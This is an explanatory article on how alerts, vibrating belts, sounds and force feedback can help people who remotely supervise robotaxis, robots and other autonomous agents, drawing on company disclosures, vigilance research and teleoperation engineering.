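# Alerts and tactile feedback for people who supervise AI agents at a distance

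## What does a remote supervisor do, and what cues does distance remove?

Remote supervision means overseeing, from a distance, a machine or program that acts on its own. This agent may be a robotaxi, a drone, a robot in a place too dangerous for people, or a program that writes and runs code. The operator, or supervisor, monitors, advises or controls the agent. Operators know only what they receive over the link, which in most systems is video, maps and text. Designers therefore add alerts, which are signals meant to draw the operator's attention, and alarms, which are alerts about an abnormal state that needs a response. Some also add tactile feedback, which is any signal the operator feels on the skin, such as a vibration in the seat or a wristband. Cockpits, hospital wards and the control rooms of process plants had alarms long before robotaxis existed, and much of what researchers know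 about alarms comes from those settings.

### Three roles

In remote monitoring, the operator watches the agent for problems. In remote assistance, the operator gives information or advice, and the agent acts on it. In direct teleoperation, the operator steers the agent.

Much of what the public knows about how driverless-vehicle companies divide this work comes from letters that seven of them sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose their words carefully, since most are eager to show that nobody drives their vehicles remotely. The letter from Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, is typical. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared Aurora's staff to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers, and wrote that the staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate.

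Zoox, a robotaxi company, comes closest to remote monitoring. Its general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, wrote in the company's reply that staff monitor the fleet with a tool that shows what the driving system detects, including sounds, and its planned actions. He wrote that staff are not "in the loop" until the car sends a request. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns them one. Neither account describes staff continuously watching a single vehicle.

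Waymo's service is the clearest example of remote assistance. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and software matches the request with a free operator certified for that kind of task. The operator may just check whether the cabin is clean, or may suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the answer. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, said in Waymo's letter that the whole exchange takes seconds and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. About 70 operators are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles.

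Advice can still do harm. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote operator, which it could have rejected.

Tesla allows direct teleoperation. Karen Steakley, its director of public policy, described it in Tesla's letter as a last resort after every other intervention has failed. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or below, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Before resorting to this, operators can move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, change its route or reboot its systems. Waymo's tool is much more limited. A specially trained operator could prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says it has never used this outside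 training.

The trade site Electrek, in *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), found three crashes by remote drivers in Tesla's reports to the US road-safety regulator. The cars hit a metal fence at 8 mph, a construction barricade at 9 mph and a tree stump at 2 mph. UA.News, in *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, relayed a later Electrek count that added a parked SUV hit at about 0.4 mph and a dumpster at about 1 mph. These counts can't be turned into a crash rate, because crash reports leave out the rescues that went well and Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. The reports do show that people at a distance misjudge obstacles even at walking pace or slower, when there is usually time to stop.

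### What stays behind in the cab

Every role depends on a communication link, which adds delay. Latency is the time between an event at the agent and its display to the operator, or between a command and its effect. Companies often quote a narrower figure, the time information takes to travel one way. Waymo gives medians of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, excluding the time an operator needs to read and answer a request. The delay can also differ by direction. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey's office that information takes 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and 80 milliseconds to return. A car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

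A faster link would not restore cues that the cameras and microphones never picked up. The table lists the cues a person in a cab or cockpit gets without trying, and the errors to expect when those cues are missing.

| Cue | What it tells someone on board | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and tilt | Changes of speed, cornering, slope | Wrong speed for the conditions; late notice of a slope |
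| Vibration | Road surface, tyre grip, light contact | Driving on after touching a kerb or an object |
| Engine and outside sound | Strain on the motor, horns, sirens, voices | Late response to a fault or to other road users |
| Smell | Smoke, fuel, hot brakes | A fault that goes unnoticed until a sensor trips |
| Peripheral vision | One's own motion, things approaching from the side | Misjudged gaps; confusion about which way the vehicle faces |
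| Resistance in the controls | Grip, load, a jammed wheel | Too much steering or too much force |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. The entry for smell rests on common sense. The entry for speed has better support. Remote drivers find it hard to judge how fast they are going without the push of the seat and the feel of the tyres on the road, and Tang and colleagues (2013) connected the same loss with difficulty in staying engaged in the task. The entries for tilt and resistance draw on a study of remote ship operation. Porathe and colleagues (2014) noted that crews often switch off the autopilot in rough water and steer by hand to feel how the ship moves, but a helmsman on shore cannot feel that motion.

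Narrow vision led to an accident at a robot rescue competition in 2002. An operator turned his robot's camera 90 degrees to the left to inspect something and forgot to turn it back. He thought he was looking straight ahead and drove the robot into the crowd. Yanco and Drury (2004), who analysed the run, classed the accident as a failure of awareness. Someone sitting in a vehicle would be unlikely to make the same mistake. A flat forward view also weakens depth cues, because near and far objects don't shift against each other as they do when a person moves their head.

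Distance also removes operators' own exposure to danger. Some remote drivers have described the work as driving "deaf" or said it feels like a game. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which drafts international vehicle rules, warned in 2020 that this detachment may lower an operator's perception of risk.

The loss of cues at a distance may help explain Tesla's crashes, but Tesla's account of the one in Houston does not establish this. The car had left a dead-end road for a grassy slope when it struck what Tesla called a hidden stump. A driver in the seat would have felt the slope but might not have seen the stump. Tesla's account, as Electrek quotes it, does not say what the operator could see or hear.

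A remote operator can know more than a driver. The car carries cameras facing every way, along with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and other cars in the fleet can report a closed road before this one reaches it. But most of this extra information arrives on screens, where the operator has to look for it, while a driver feels the seat tilt without looking. Each added display also takes effort to read, so more information can leave an operator worse off. This is the main reason for trying touch and sound, which might convey some of the information without giving the operator something else to look at.

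### Situation awareness

The missing cues used to support what researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who has studied pilots and other operators since the 1980s, defined it in 1988 as having three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

Suppose a robotaxi stops for a group of people in the road and sends a request. An operator who sees the people on the video has reached the first level, perception. The second level, comprehension, means telling whether they are crossing slowly, in which case a driver might reasonably edge forward, or standing around someone who is hurt, in which case the car should stay stopped. The third level, projection, means predicting what will happen next. In a real example from Waymo, the car did this itself when a remote operator suggested a path around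 an obstacle. It delayed taking the path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

The levels take different amounts of time. Lu and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of traffic on a three-lane road. Viewers needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the layout well, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were moving relative to their own. They were watching a screen, as remote operators do, but had nothing else to attend to.

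Drivers inside a partly automated car take over much faster. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured about 3 seconds on real roads. But those drivers had been in the car all along and already knew something about the traffic, weather and speed. A remote operator usually has no such context and first learns of the situation from the alert.

The content of an alert can therefore make a large difference. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on rough ground, Scholtz and colleagues (2004) timed how long remote operators took to understand the situation after a call for help. Operators took about 29 seconds when the vehicle gave the cause, such as the failure of its planned route, and about 162 seconds when it did not. Some of this gap may arise because faults that a vehicle cannot identify are probably harder for people to diagnose too. Even so, a gap of more than two minutes is a strong reason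 to send the cause with the request whenever the agent has it. Waymo's figure of a few seconds is not comparable, because its operators mostly answer a specific question.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

One could try to avoid the cold start by having operators watch all the time. Two well-established problems stand in the way.

The vigilance decrement is the fall in a person's ability to notice rare signals as a watch goes on. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, demonstrated it in 1948 after the Royal Air Force asked why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. In his two-hour clock test, participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps and reported occasional double steps. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. When they alternated half an hour of watching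 with half an hour of rest, the decline largely disappeared. Later work has changed the explanation more than the finding. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that watchers tire because the task is demanding, whereas earlier writers had blamed boredom.

Mackworth's result is relevant to working hours, although it applies less directly to staff who answer requests than to staff who watch. In their letters to Markey, Aurora says its staff work 12-hour shifts with a lunch break and additional breaks, while May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, says it requires ten minutes' rest for every 75 minutes worked.

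The other difficulty, the out-of-the-loop problem, is that people who have left work to automation are slow to take it back when the automation fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator must step in during a crisis with skills that have faded from lack of practice and little knowledge of what the process has been doing. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge argued that nobody can watch for unlikely faults for much more than half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to monitor for them, and she asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

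Endsley and Kiris tested the problem experimentally in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which in some conditions only advised them and in others decided alone. When the system failed, those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had perceived the elements of the situation about as well as the others but understood them less well, which is a loss at Endsley's second level. The effect was smaller for people who had kept a share of the decisions. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and found more broadly that automation improved routine performance but worsened the response to failure, especially when it chose actions as well as analysing information. Robotaxis and coding agents both choose actions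 and carry them out.

### State, actions and errors

An operator who drops into an unfamiliar scene, or who has half stopped watching a familiar one, needs three things from a feedback system.

A remote supervisor first needs to know the agent's state: where it is, how fast it is moving, whether it is tilted or touching something, and whether its sensors and link are working properly. Someone on board senses most of this through the body.

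The operator also needs to know the agent's actions, including those it is about to take. Zoox displays the car's planned actions, which gives the operator a chance to object before the car moves.

Finally, the supervisor needs to know about the agent's errors, and their cause when the agent can identify it. The agent detects some errors itself, such as collisions, and Waymo says it designed its collision alerts to reach operators in about 100 milliseconds. But the agent does not recognise every error. A car that takes bad advice and drives past a school bus detects no fault to report, so an operator can catch the mistake only from an accurate picture of the car's state and actions.

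## What can touch and sound tell an operator?

An operator watching a video feed can still feel a buzz at the waist or hear a tone. Such a signal can indicate an agent's state, actions or errors, as long as the operator recognises it. People can often tell apart two slightly different vibrations felt one after the other, but identifying a single vibration with nothing to compare it to is much harder. Most alerts arrive one at a time, so a designer needs to know how many signals people can identify.

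### How skin feels vibration

Nerve endings called mechanoreceptors respond when something presses, stretches or shakes the skin. *The Role of Tactile Cueing in Multimodal Displays* (Wenzel and Godfroy-Cooper, 2021), a review for NASA, describes four main types.

| Receptor | Frequencies it responds to | Area of skin it covers | Main sensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel discs | 0.3–3 Hz | Small | Steady pressure, fine detail |
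| Meissner corpuscles | 3–40 Hz | Small | Flutter; helps control grip |
| Ruffini endings | 15–400 Hz | Large | Stretching |
| Pacinian corpuscles | 10–500 Hz | Large | Rapid vibration |

Meissner corpuscles occur mainly in hairless skin such as the fingertips, so an operator feels a motor on the waist or back largely through the Pacinian corpuscles. All parts of the body are most sensitive to vibration at about 150 to 300 Hz, but the fingertips detect much weaker vibrations than the abdomen does.

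Fingertips are also best at telling locations apart. People can feel two points there as separate when they are about 2 mm apart, but operators need their fingers for the controls. On the back, older tests with steady pressure found a limit of 20 to 40 mm, while a test with vibration found a limit of 10 or 11 mm. *Relative vibrotactile spatial acuity of the torso* reports experiments with small coin-shaped motors placed over the spine. People still judged location better than chance when the motors were 13 mm apart, though clearly worse than at wider spacings.

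Motors in a grid need to be well spaced for people to tell which one has buzzed. Wenzel and Godfroy-Cooper cite an 84 per cent success rate for nine motors spaced 60 mm apart on the back, but only 53 per cent for nine motors 25 mm apart on the forearm. People locate vibrations best near landmarks such as the wrist, elbow, navel and spine. The wrist is therefore a good place for one or two motors, but it has little room for more.

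A belt can hold vibrating motors all the way around the waist. In a 2004 experiment, wearers correctly identified which motor was vibrating 74 per cent of the time with twelve motors, 92 per cent with eight and 97 per cent with six. Their accuracy was 2 to 5 percentage points higher when the belt had motors directly over the navel and spine.

### What the motors can vary

Many phones and cheap wearables contain an eccentric rotating mass, a small motor that spins an off-centre weight. Speeding it up makes the vibration both stronger and higher in frequency, so a designer cannot easily change one without the other. The weight also needs time to spin up and stop, which blurs short pulses. These motors suit tactile displays that vary only which motors run and for how long.

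In a linear resonant actuator, an alternating current drives a magnet up and down on a spring. This type of actuator gives better control of strength, but works well only near its resonant frequency, typically 200 to 300 Hz. In a voice coil, as in a loudspeaker, a current pushes a coil through a magnetic field. Some voice coils reproduce a wide range of frequencies and waveforms, but others have a narrow range. These categories are loose. Wenzel and Godfroy-Cooper class the C2 tactor, which many researchers use, as a linear resonant actuator, while other researchers call it a voice coil.

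A tactile code that works on one device may fail on another. *A First Investigation into the Effectiveness of Tactons* (Brown, Brewster and Purchase, 2005) compared the C2 with a cheaper device made for tactile hearing aids. Participants felt pairs of vibrations on a fingertip and chose the rougher. A 250 Hz vibration feels rough when it swells and fades some 20 to 50 times a second. People using the C2 could tell four levels of roughness apart, and those using the cheaper device could tell three. Only nine people tried each device, so differences between the people may explain part of the result.

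### How many levels people can tell apart

| What varies | Levels to plan for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Location on the waist | 6 to 8 | Confusion between neighbours at the sides |
| Rhythm | At least 3 | Takes time to play |
| Duration | About 3 | Long pulses annoy people |
| Intensity | About 3 | Feels different from site to site |
| Frequency | 3 to 5 on a finger | Changes with intensity |

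Location and rhythm have the best evidence. Brown and colleagues found in 2005 that people identified three rhythms with 93 per cent accuracy. *Designing Distinguishable Mid-Air Ultrasound Tactons with Temporal Parameters* (2024) found that rhythm did more than strength to make patterns feel different, for both ordinary vibrations and ultrasound focused on the skin from a distance.

The entry for duration is based on Vibratese, a language of vibrations that the American psychologist Frank Geldard introduced in 1957, which used three durations. Pulses become easier to identify as they lengthen from 80 to 320 milliseconds, but people prefer alerts of 50 to 200 milliseconds and find longer ones annoying.

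Published figures for vibration intensity and frequency can mislead designers. One estimate was that people can discriminate 15 intensities on hairy skin, but Geldard thought only three were usable in a display. A European telecommunications standard of 2002 recommended nine levels of frequency, but Wenzel and Godfroy-Cooper doubt that people could identify so many without a lot of training. People feel a change in frequency only when it reaches roughly 30 per cent, whereas they can hear a change of 0.3 per cent. A stronger vibration also feels higher in pitch.

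Roughness may be a better choice than frequency, at least at the wrist. In a study of a wrist display, *Heterogeneous Stroke* (2025), all 12 participants said they could tell levels of roughness apart well, but only 7 said the same of frequency. These are opinions, though the participants' errors followed the same pattern.

### Combining codes into tactons

*Tactons* (Brewster and Brown, 2004) proposed combining such parameters into structured messages called tactons, or tactile icons. Like an icon on a screen, a tacton has parts with agreed meanings that the user must learn.

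Brown, Brewster and Purchase (2006), in *Multidimensional Tactons for Non-Visual Information Presentation in Mobile Devices*, tested how much information one tacton can convey. Each tacton announced a diary appointment. Rhythm gave the type of appointment, roughness its importance, and position on the forearm the time remaining. Each parameter had three values, which made 27 tactons. After some practice, participants identified the rhythm 97 per cent of the time and the position 96 per cent, but roughness only 50 per cent. They got all three right in 48 per cent of trials, close to the 47 per cent obtained by multiplying the three rates. The rate for complete messages cannot exceed the rate for the least recognisable parameter. Reducing the number of values of one parameter raised the rate for complete messages to 81 per cent.

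Even these figures likely overstate how well operators would do in a control room. The participants had nothing else to do, each tacton played up to four times with a one-second pause between repeats, and the researchers excluded three of the 16 people as outliers.

People can use tactons while doing other work, with some loss of accuracy and speed. Hameed and colleagues (2006) gave participants in a water-control task vibrations that described a waiting job. Participants correctly identified the kind of job from the vibration's location 94 per cent of the time, its urgency from the frequency 90 per cent of the time and its expected length from the duration 83 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, participants would have understood all three parts of about 70 per cent of the messages. The vibrations still led to better decisions about when to switch tasks than plain interruptions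 did. When Chan and colleagues (2005) added workload, people took significantly longer to detect seven patterns they had learned easily.

*Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation* (Huang, Aseeri and colleagues, 2026) tested wristbands on people operating simulated robot arms. The wristbands squeeze to confirm a stable grasp and vibrate to warn of a slip. Because the two signals feel different, operators don't have to tell similar buzzes apart. The feedback helped when operators worked with both hands but made little difference when they used one.

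### Direction on the torso

A vibration that signals direction takes much less learning than an abstract code, because a buzz on the left side already feels like "left". Angus Rupert of the US Navy used this in the Tactile Situation Awareness System, a set of motors worn on the torso to keep pilots oriented when they cannot see the horizon. A later version has motors in the seat cushion, shoulder harness and belt. In helicopter hovering trials, the position of the vibration showed the direction of drift and the pulse pattern showed its speed. Four test pilots could control the aircraft mainly by touch, with few visual cues, and reported less workload. This was a small sample of skilled pilots who already knew what drift feels like.

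Jan van Erp, a Dutch researcher, simplified the equipment to a belt with eight motors. In tests reported in 2005, people on foot, a helicopter pilot and a boat pilot all reached their waypoints by following the position of the vibration. Van Erp also used the timing of the pulses to indicate distance, but this did not make the walkers any faster. People may ignore a second cue if they can do the task without it.

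### Speech, tones and continuous sound

Spoken alerts can carry almost any message, and operators need no training to understand them. But even a short one like "pedestrian, front right" takes a second or more to say, and operators who are talking to a passenger or a colleague may miss it.

Abstract tones are faster, but people can identify only a few. George Miller's 1956 review of identification experiments put the limit at about six pitches or five levels of loudness for most listeners. Brewster (2008) distinguished simple beeps from earcons, which are short musical patterns with an assigned meaning. Earcons can combine rhythm, pitch and instrument, so they can convey more messages than tactons, but users still have to learn what each one means.

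Auditory icons are everyday sounds that suggest their meaning, such as a car horn for a collision. They are easy to learn but can provoke too strong a response. In a 1999 experiment by Robert Graham, drivers reacted faster to a horn or the screech of tyres than to a tone or a spoken warning, but they also braked more often when there was no collision to avoid.

In sonification, a sound changes continuously with a variable. The best-known example is the hospital pulse oximeter, which beeps at each heartbeat and lowers its pitch as the patient's blood oxygen falls. An anaesthetist can hear a decline while watching the surgery. A remote driver could similarly hear motor strain through a tone that rises with the current. Sonification conveys trends better than exact values, since few people can name a pitch. A continuous sound can also become tiresome, and an operator with six vehicles could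 hardly follow six such sounds at once.

Headphones can also indicate direction by making a tone seem to come from one side, although listeners often confuse front with back. A vibrating belt avoids that error, and its signals do not disturb people at the next desk.

### When the eyes are busy

The usual reason for moving signals to touch or sound comes from multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens has developed since about 1980. It holds that people have separate pools of mental capacity, so two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same ones. Wickens separates perceiving and thinking from responding, spatial from verbal material, and sight from hearing and, later, touch. He also separates focal vision, which people use to read and recognise things, from ambient vision, which they use to sense movement and orientation. In a version published in 2002, predicted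 interference is the two tasks' combined demands plus a penalty for the resources they share.

The theory predicts that a pop-up map will interfere badly when an operator is tracing a path around roadworks on a screen, because both tasks need sight and spatial thought. A spoken message should interfere less. A directional buzz doesn't need the eyes but still needs spatial thought, so it should interfere somewhat. *An Investigation into the Use of Tactons to Present Progress Information* (Brewster and King, 2005) provides evidence for the basic prediction. Participants who were doing another visual task followed a download better through vibrations that quickened towards the end than through a progress bar.

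The psychologist David Navon objected in 1984 that the idea of mental resources may explain nothing, because a theorist can say that two tasks share a resource if they interfere and use different ones if they don't. He thought that many conflicts arise because the output of one task disrupts the other. Harold Pashler argued in 1994 that people can choose only one response at a time, a bottleneck that applies whichever senses the signals came through. If he is right, a tactile belt can help an operator notice a hazard but not decide about two hazards at once.

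The senses also share some of the mechanisms that direct attention. A tap on one side helps people detect things they see on that side faster. This is useful for alerts, but hard to reconcile with the theory that the senses draw on separate pools of attention. Applied results vary accordingly. In one driving simulator, drivers braked no faster with light, sound and vibration combined than with any one of them alone. In another, sound and vibration together worked better than either alone, perhaps because both came from straight ahead. In a simulated air traffic control task, adding sound to a red highlight helped, but adding vibration did not. The theory therefore predicts reasonably well what operators will notice, but less well what they will do next.

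### Masking, movement and long shifts

Vibration travels through skin, so one motor can make another harder to feel. When pulses follow each other at nearby places with gaps of 20 to 300 milliseconds, people often feel taps hopping along the skin between the motors. Designers can use this illusion to suggest movement, but two separate warnings sent too quickly may produce it by accident. People also miss changes in the position or strength of a vibration (tactile change blindness), so a hazard signal that slowly grows stronger is risky.

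Prolonged vibration makes the skin less sensitive, and recovery may take minutes. This adaptation is a reason to signal changes of state with short bursts and to avoid a constant hum meaning "all is well".

Movement weakens touch too. The nervous system damps sensation from a moving limb, so an operator who is steering may miss a buzz on the wrist. Attention may matter as much. Two people who had identified four directional patterns almost perfectly on the ground were right only 44 per cent of the time on flights that produced brief weightlessness. A follow-up found that weightlessness did not make vibrations feel weaker, and the researchers suspected that the wearers had been too occupied with controlling their bodies. Reading tactile signals is easier for a seated operator, and pilots have done it in shaking aircraft.

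Learning time limits how many tactile patterns a system can use. In one study, people learned nine arbitrary patterns in about 25 minutes, but then identified only 73 to 81 per cent of them. Design World, a trade site, quotes Lynette Jones of MIT as saying that nobody will spend hours learning what a signal means. She prefers patterns that people grasp at once, such as a row of vibrations running from left to right for "turn right". Remote operators are trained, so they could learn more patterns than phone buyers, but they would need to remember a rare alarm months later.

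Researchers have studied comfort less. The Dutch astronaut André Kuipers tried van Erp's vest of 56 motors on the International Space Station. The vest helped him orient himself, but it was bulky, and he reacted more slowly to signals from the upper and lower rows, where it probably fit less well. A belt for Aurora's 12-hour shifts would have to stay snug through meals and changes of posture without making the wearer hot or sore.

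### A belt with eight motors

Suppose a robotaxi operator wears a belt with eight evenly spaced motors, including one over the navel and one over the spine. The motor over the navel represents the front of the car. Each alert is a burst from one motor and has three parts.

| Information | Code |
|---|---|
| Direction of the hazard | Which of the eight motors vibrates |
| State of the car: driving, waiting for help, faulty | Seven short pulses; four longer pulses; one short and one very long |
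| Urgency: low, medium, high | Smooth; rough; very rough |

This gives 72 possible messages. The belt experiment suggests that operators would get the direction right 92 per cent of the time, and the forearm results of Brown and colleagues suggest 97 per cent for rhythm and 50 per cent for roughness. Multiplying these rates suggests that operators would read every part of an alert correctly about 45 per cent of the time. When they made a mistake, they would most often misread the urgency.

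Errors of direction would be most common at the wearer's sides, away from the navel and spine. Most would be off by one motor, so a cyclist on the car's right would seem to be at its front right or rear right. That matters little if the operator still looks at the correct side of the picture. Two hazards at once are a bigger problem because, if neighbouring motors vibrate together, the wearer may feel one stronger buzz between them and could mistake it for a single, more urgent hazard.

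The operator can also misjudge a hazard's direction, because the belt turns with the chair and the camera may turn independently of the car. If the camera is facing left, an operator who feels a buzz at the navel may look for the hazard in the middle of the screen, when it is in front of the car and out of view. The display should always mark the front of the car.

This code has to assign a direction even to a fault in the car's computer, which has none. A designer could instead play state messages on all eight motors, turning each one down because the vibration feels stronger when more motors are active. Hazard alerts would then need to convey only direction and urgency. Two levels of urgency would be safer than three, with a single burst for low and a quick repeat for high. If operators identified urgency correctly 90 per cent of the time, as Hameed's participants did, they would understand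 both the direction and the urgency of about 83 per cent of hazard alerts. The designer would still have to test the repeated burst alongside the rhythms used for state messages, because a busy operator could mistake it for a longer pattern.

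## How can an operator feel what a distant machine touches?

An operator can learn from a buzz at the waist that a robot arm has touched something and on which side. The buzz conveys much less about how hard the arm is pressing or whether the object is giving way, both of which a person turning a valve by hand can feel. Force feedback restores some of this information by pushing on the operator's hand through a motorised control, but a delay in the link can make that control shake or kick.

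### The force-feedback loop

The operator moves a motorised joystick or a small jointed arm, and a computer sends the movements to the robot, which copies them. When the robot's tool meets an object, a sensor measures the force and the robot sends the measurement back. Motors in the joystick or arm then push the operator's hand with the same force or a scaled version of it.

With an ordinary alert, the operator decides how to respond. Force feedback moves the hand directly, and that movement becomes the robot's next command before the operator has had time to think. If the delay is T seconds each way, trouble develops like this on a hard surface:

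1. The hand passes the point of contact but feels nothing for 2T seconds, because its movement takes T to reach the robot and the force takes T to return. Meanwhile it keeps pushing.
2. The force arrives and pushes the hand back.
3. As the hand retreats, the force on it still matches its position 2T seconds earlier, when it was further in. The hand flies back further than a real surface would send it.
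4. The operator pushes forward again, the tool hits harder than before, and the bouncing grows.

The surface pushes back too weakly as the hand presses in and too strongly as the hand withdraws, so the hand gets back more energy than it put in.

Hard surfaces are worst because the damping needed to keep the control loop stable rises in proportion to the surface's stiffness. If the surface acts like a spring of stiffness K, and the hand has moved a distance x past the point of contact at speed v, the operator feels a force of K·x(t − 2T), where 2T is the round-trip delay. For a short delay, this is roughly K·x − 2TK·v. The first term is the spring force the operator would feel without delay. The second pushes the hand in the direction it is already moving, the opposite of friction. The loop settles only if the real friction and damping in the hand and the control exceed 2TK. For a stiffness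 of 1,000 newtons per metre and a round trip of 50 milliseconds, a hand moving at 10 centimetres per second needs a drag of 5 newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram.

Simple force feedback therefore does not work for hard contact over slow links. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that delays of 20 to 100 milliseconds can severely degrade performance. Motional reports a round-trip delay of 380 milliseconds for its robotaxis.

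### Passivity and wave variables

Engineers analyse the problem in terms of energy. A passive system can store energy or lose it, but cannot create it. Springs, masses and dampers are passive, and passive systems remain passive when joined. This is useful because a designer can't know everything a robot will touch or how firmly each operator will grip. If the hand, the robot and its surroundings are all passive, the designer only has to make the link passive too.

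The condition for the link is

∫ (F₁v₁ − F₂v₂) dt ≥ −E₀

at every moment, where the integral runs from the start of operation. F₁ and v₁ are the force and velocity at the operator's end, F₂ and v₂ are those at the robot's end, and E₀ is the energy stored in the link at the start. Force times velocity is power, so the left side is the energy that has entered at the operator's end minus the energy that has left at the robot's end. In words, the link must never give out more than it has received plus what it held to begin with. A link that simply delays velocity and force can break this rule. The condition is stricter than stability requires, though, and a designer who insists on it may give up some performance unnecessarily.

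Günter Niemeyer and Jean-Jacques Slotine of MIT proposed a remedy in *Stable Adaptive Teleoperation* (1991), building on earlier work by Robert Anderson and Mark Spong. The two computers stop sending velocity and force separately and send mixtures of them, called wave variables:

u = (bv + F) / √(2b)  and  w = (bv − F) / √(2b)

The wave u travels to the robot and w travels back. The designer chooses the constant b, which sets the weight of velocity relative to force. The power is Fv = ½u² − ½w², so each wave carries its own energy. The link stores that energy while the wave is in transit, and the stored energy cannot be negative because u² and w² cannot be negative. The link is therefore passive for any constant delay. The robot's computer combines the arriving wave with the current measured force, so the robot starts to yield at contact without waiting for the operator.

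This method distorts what the operator feels. For slow movements, the control feels heavier by about b times T even when the robot is touching nothing, and a rigid wall feels like a spring with a stiffness of about b divided by T. With b at 20 newton-seconds per metre and a delay of 0.1 seconds each way, the control feels about 2 kilograms heavier and the wall seems to give way by about 5 millimetres for each newton of push. Raising b makes the wall feel stiffer but also makes the control feel heavier, and only a shorter delay improves both. Waves can also bounce between the two ends, and the operator feels these echoes as false contacts. Adding damping can suppress the echoes, but it makes the control feel sluggish.

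The guarantee also depends on a constant delay, but the delay on a mobile network varies. In 2002, Blake Hannaford and Jee-Hwan Ryu introduced a method that tracks the energy entering and leaving the system and adds damping whenever more has come out than went in. The operator feels this damping as extra drag at unpredictable moments.

### Force shown through another sense

The instability disappears if the feedback cannot push the hand. Sensory substitution avoids pushing the hand by presenting information from one sense through another. It began as an aid for blind people. In *Vision Substitution by Tactile Image Projection* (1969), the American neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues described a dentist's chair with 400 vibrating points in its back. A television camera controlled the points, so the sitter felt a coarse picture of the scene. Blind participants learned to recognise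 objects such as a telephone. When they aimed the camera themselves, they came to perceive the objects in front of them instead of on their backs. The result is encouraging for remote work because it suggests that a signal on the skin can come to feel like an event elsewhere if the person's own movements control the signal.

Michael Massimino and Thomas Sheridan of MIT applied the idea to robot arms in *Sensory Substitution for Force Feedback in Teleoperation* (1993). The tone grew louder or the vibration stronger as the robot pressed harder. Operators could use these signals in contact tasks, even with a delay that would have made ordinary force feedback unstable. An operator can still respond too late to a delayed tone and overcorrect, but can also slow down or wait, which is impossible when force feedback moves the control itself.

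Some later devices press or stretch the skin of the fingertip in proportion to the force, without pushing the hand. Their inventors called this "sensory subtraction" because it removes the part of ordinary force feedback that causes instability. Fingertip pressure is easier to interpret than a tone, since people already feel grip force there. But the operator loses the resistance that would stop a hand from pressing too far.

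### Friction on a touchscreen

Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Surfaces at Your Fingertips*, tried electrovibration, a cue that needs no motor and is felt only on the skin. An alternating voltage in a touchscreen attracts the fingertip to the glass, which changes the friction as the finger slides. The researchers had in mind jobs such as swabbing surfaces in a nuclear plant, where an operator steers a robot arm by moving a finger over the image from its camera.

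Twenty-one people operated a simulated arm, once with friction feedback and once with a bar graph at the side of the screen. In the response-time test, they followed a moving circle with a finger and lifted the finger when they noticed the feedback. They took 395 milliseconds with friction and 467 with the graph. Their sense of being present at the remote site scored 74 out of 100 with friction and 56 with the graph. Workload was comparable, and they followed a hidden path no more accurately with friction than with the graph.

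The faster response is weaker evidence for the touchscreen than it seems. People generally react faster to touch than to sight, and Kenan and colleagues cite typical reaction times that differ by 88 milliseconds, more than the 72 they measured. Participants also had to notice a graph at the edge of the screen while watching a circle. The paper reports two effect sizes, 0.96 and 0.79, but only 0.79 is consistent with its other statistics.

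The technique produces no sensation when the finger is still, so an operator holding a robot against a wall gets no signal. Three people felt nothing until they touched the metal case of a computer, which grounded them electrically. The study did not compare the screen with ordinary force feedback or show how the screen performs with a real robot over a slow link.

### Meaning instead of raw force

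All of these methods leave the operator to work out what a force means. A grip of 100 newtons might suit a brick but break a ceramic plate. In semantic haptic feedback, the computer interprets the force instead. Huang and colleagues tested this method with the squeezing and vibrating wristbands described earlier. In the tests with fragile objects, the vibration warned of breakage by pulsing faster, from 2 up to 20 times per second, as the grip neared the breaking force.

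Twelve people first tried different pairings of the two sensations with the two messages, and they strongly preferred a squeeze for a secure grasp and vibration for a warning. One said that the brain does not associate vibration with holding something. Another 12 people then moved fragile cubes with one robot gripper. They rated fingertip pressure as more realistic than feedback from the wristbands, but neither changed how many cubes they moved or broke.

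In the last experiment, 20 people held a slippery container with the left gripper while filling it with the right. A pad that presses on the fingertips cannot reproduce slipping, and some people stopped noticing its constant pressure. The wristbands let participants attend to the left hand without looking at it, and participants rated their awareness of the robot and object higher with them than with fingertip pressure. They broke an average of 7.4 cubes with the wristbands, 10.4 with fingertip pressure and 10.7 with no feedback.

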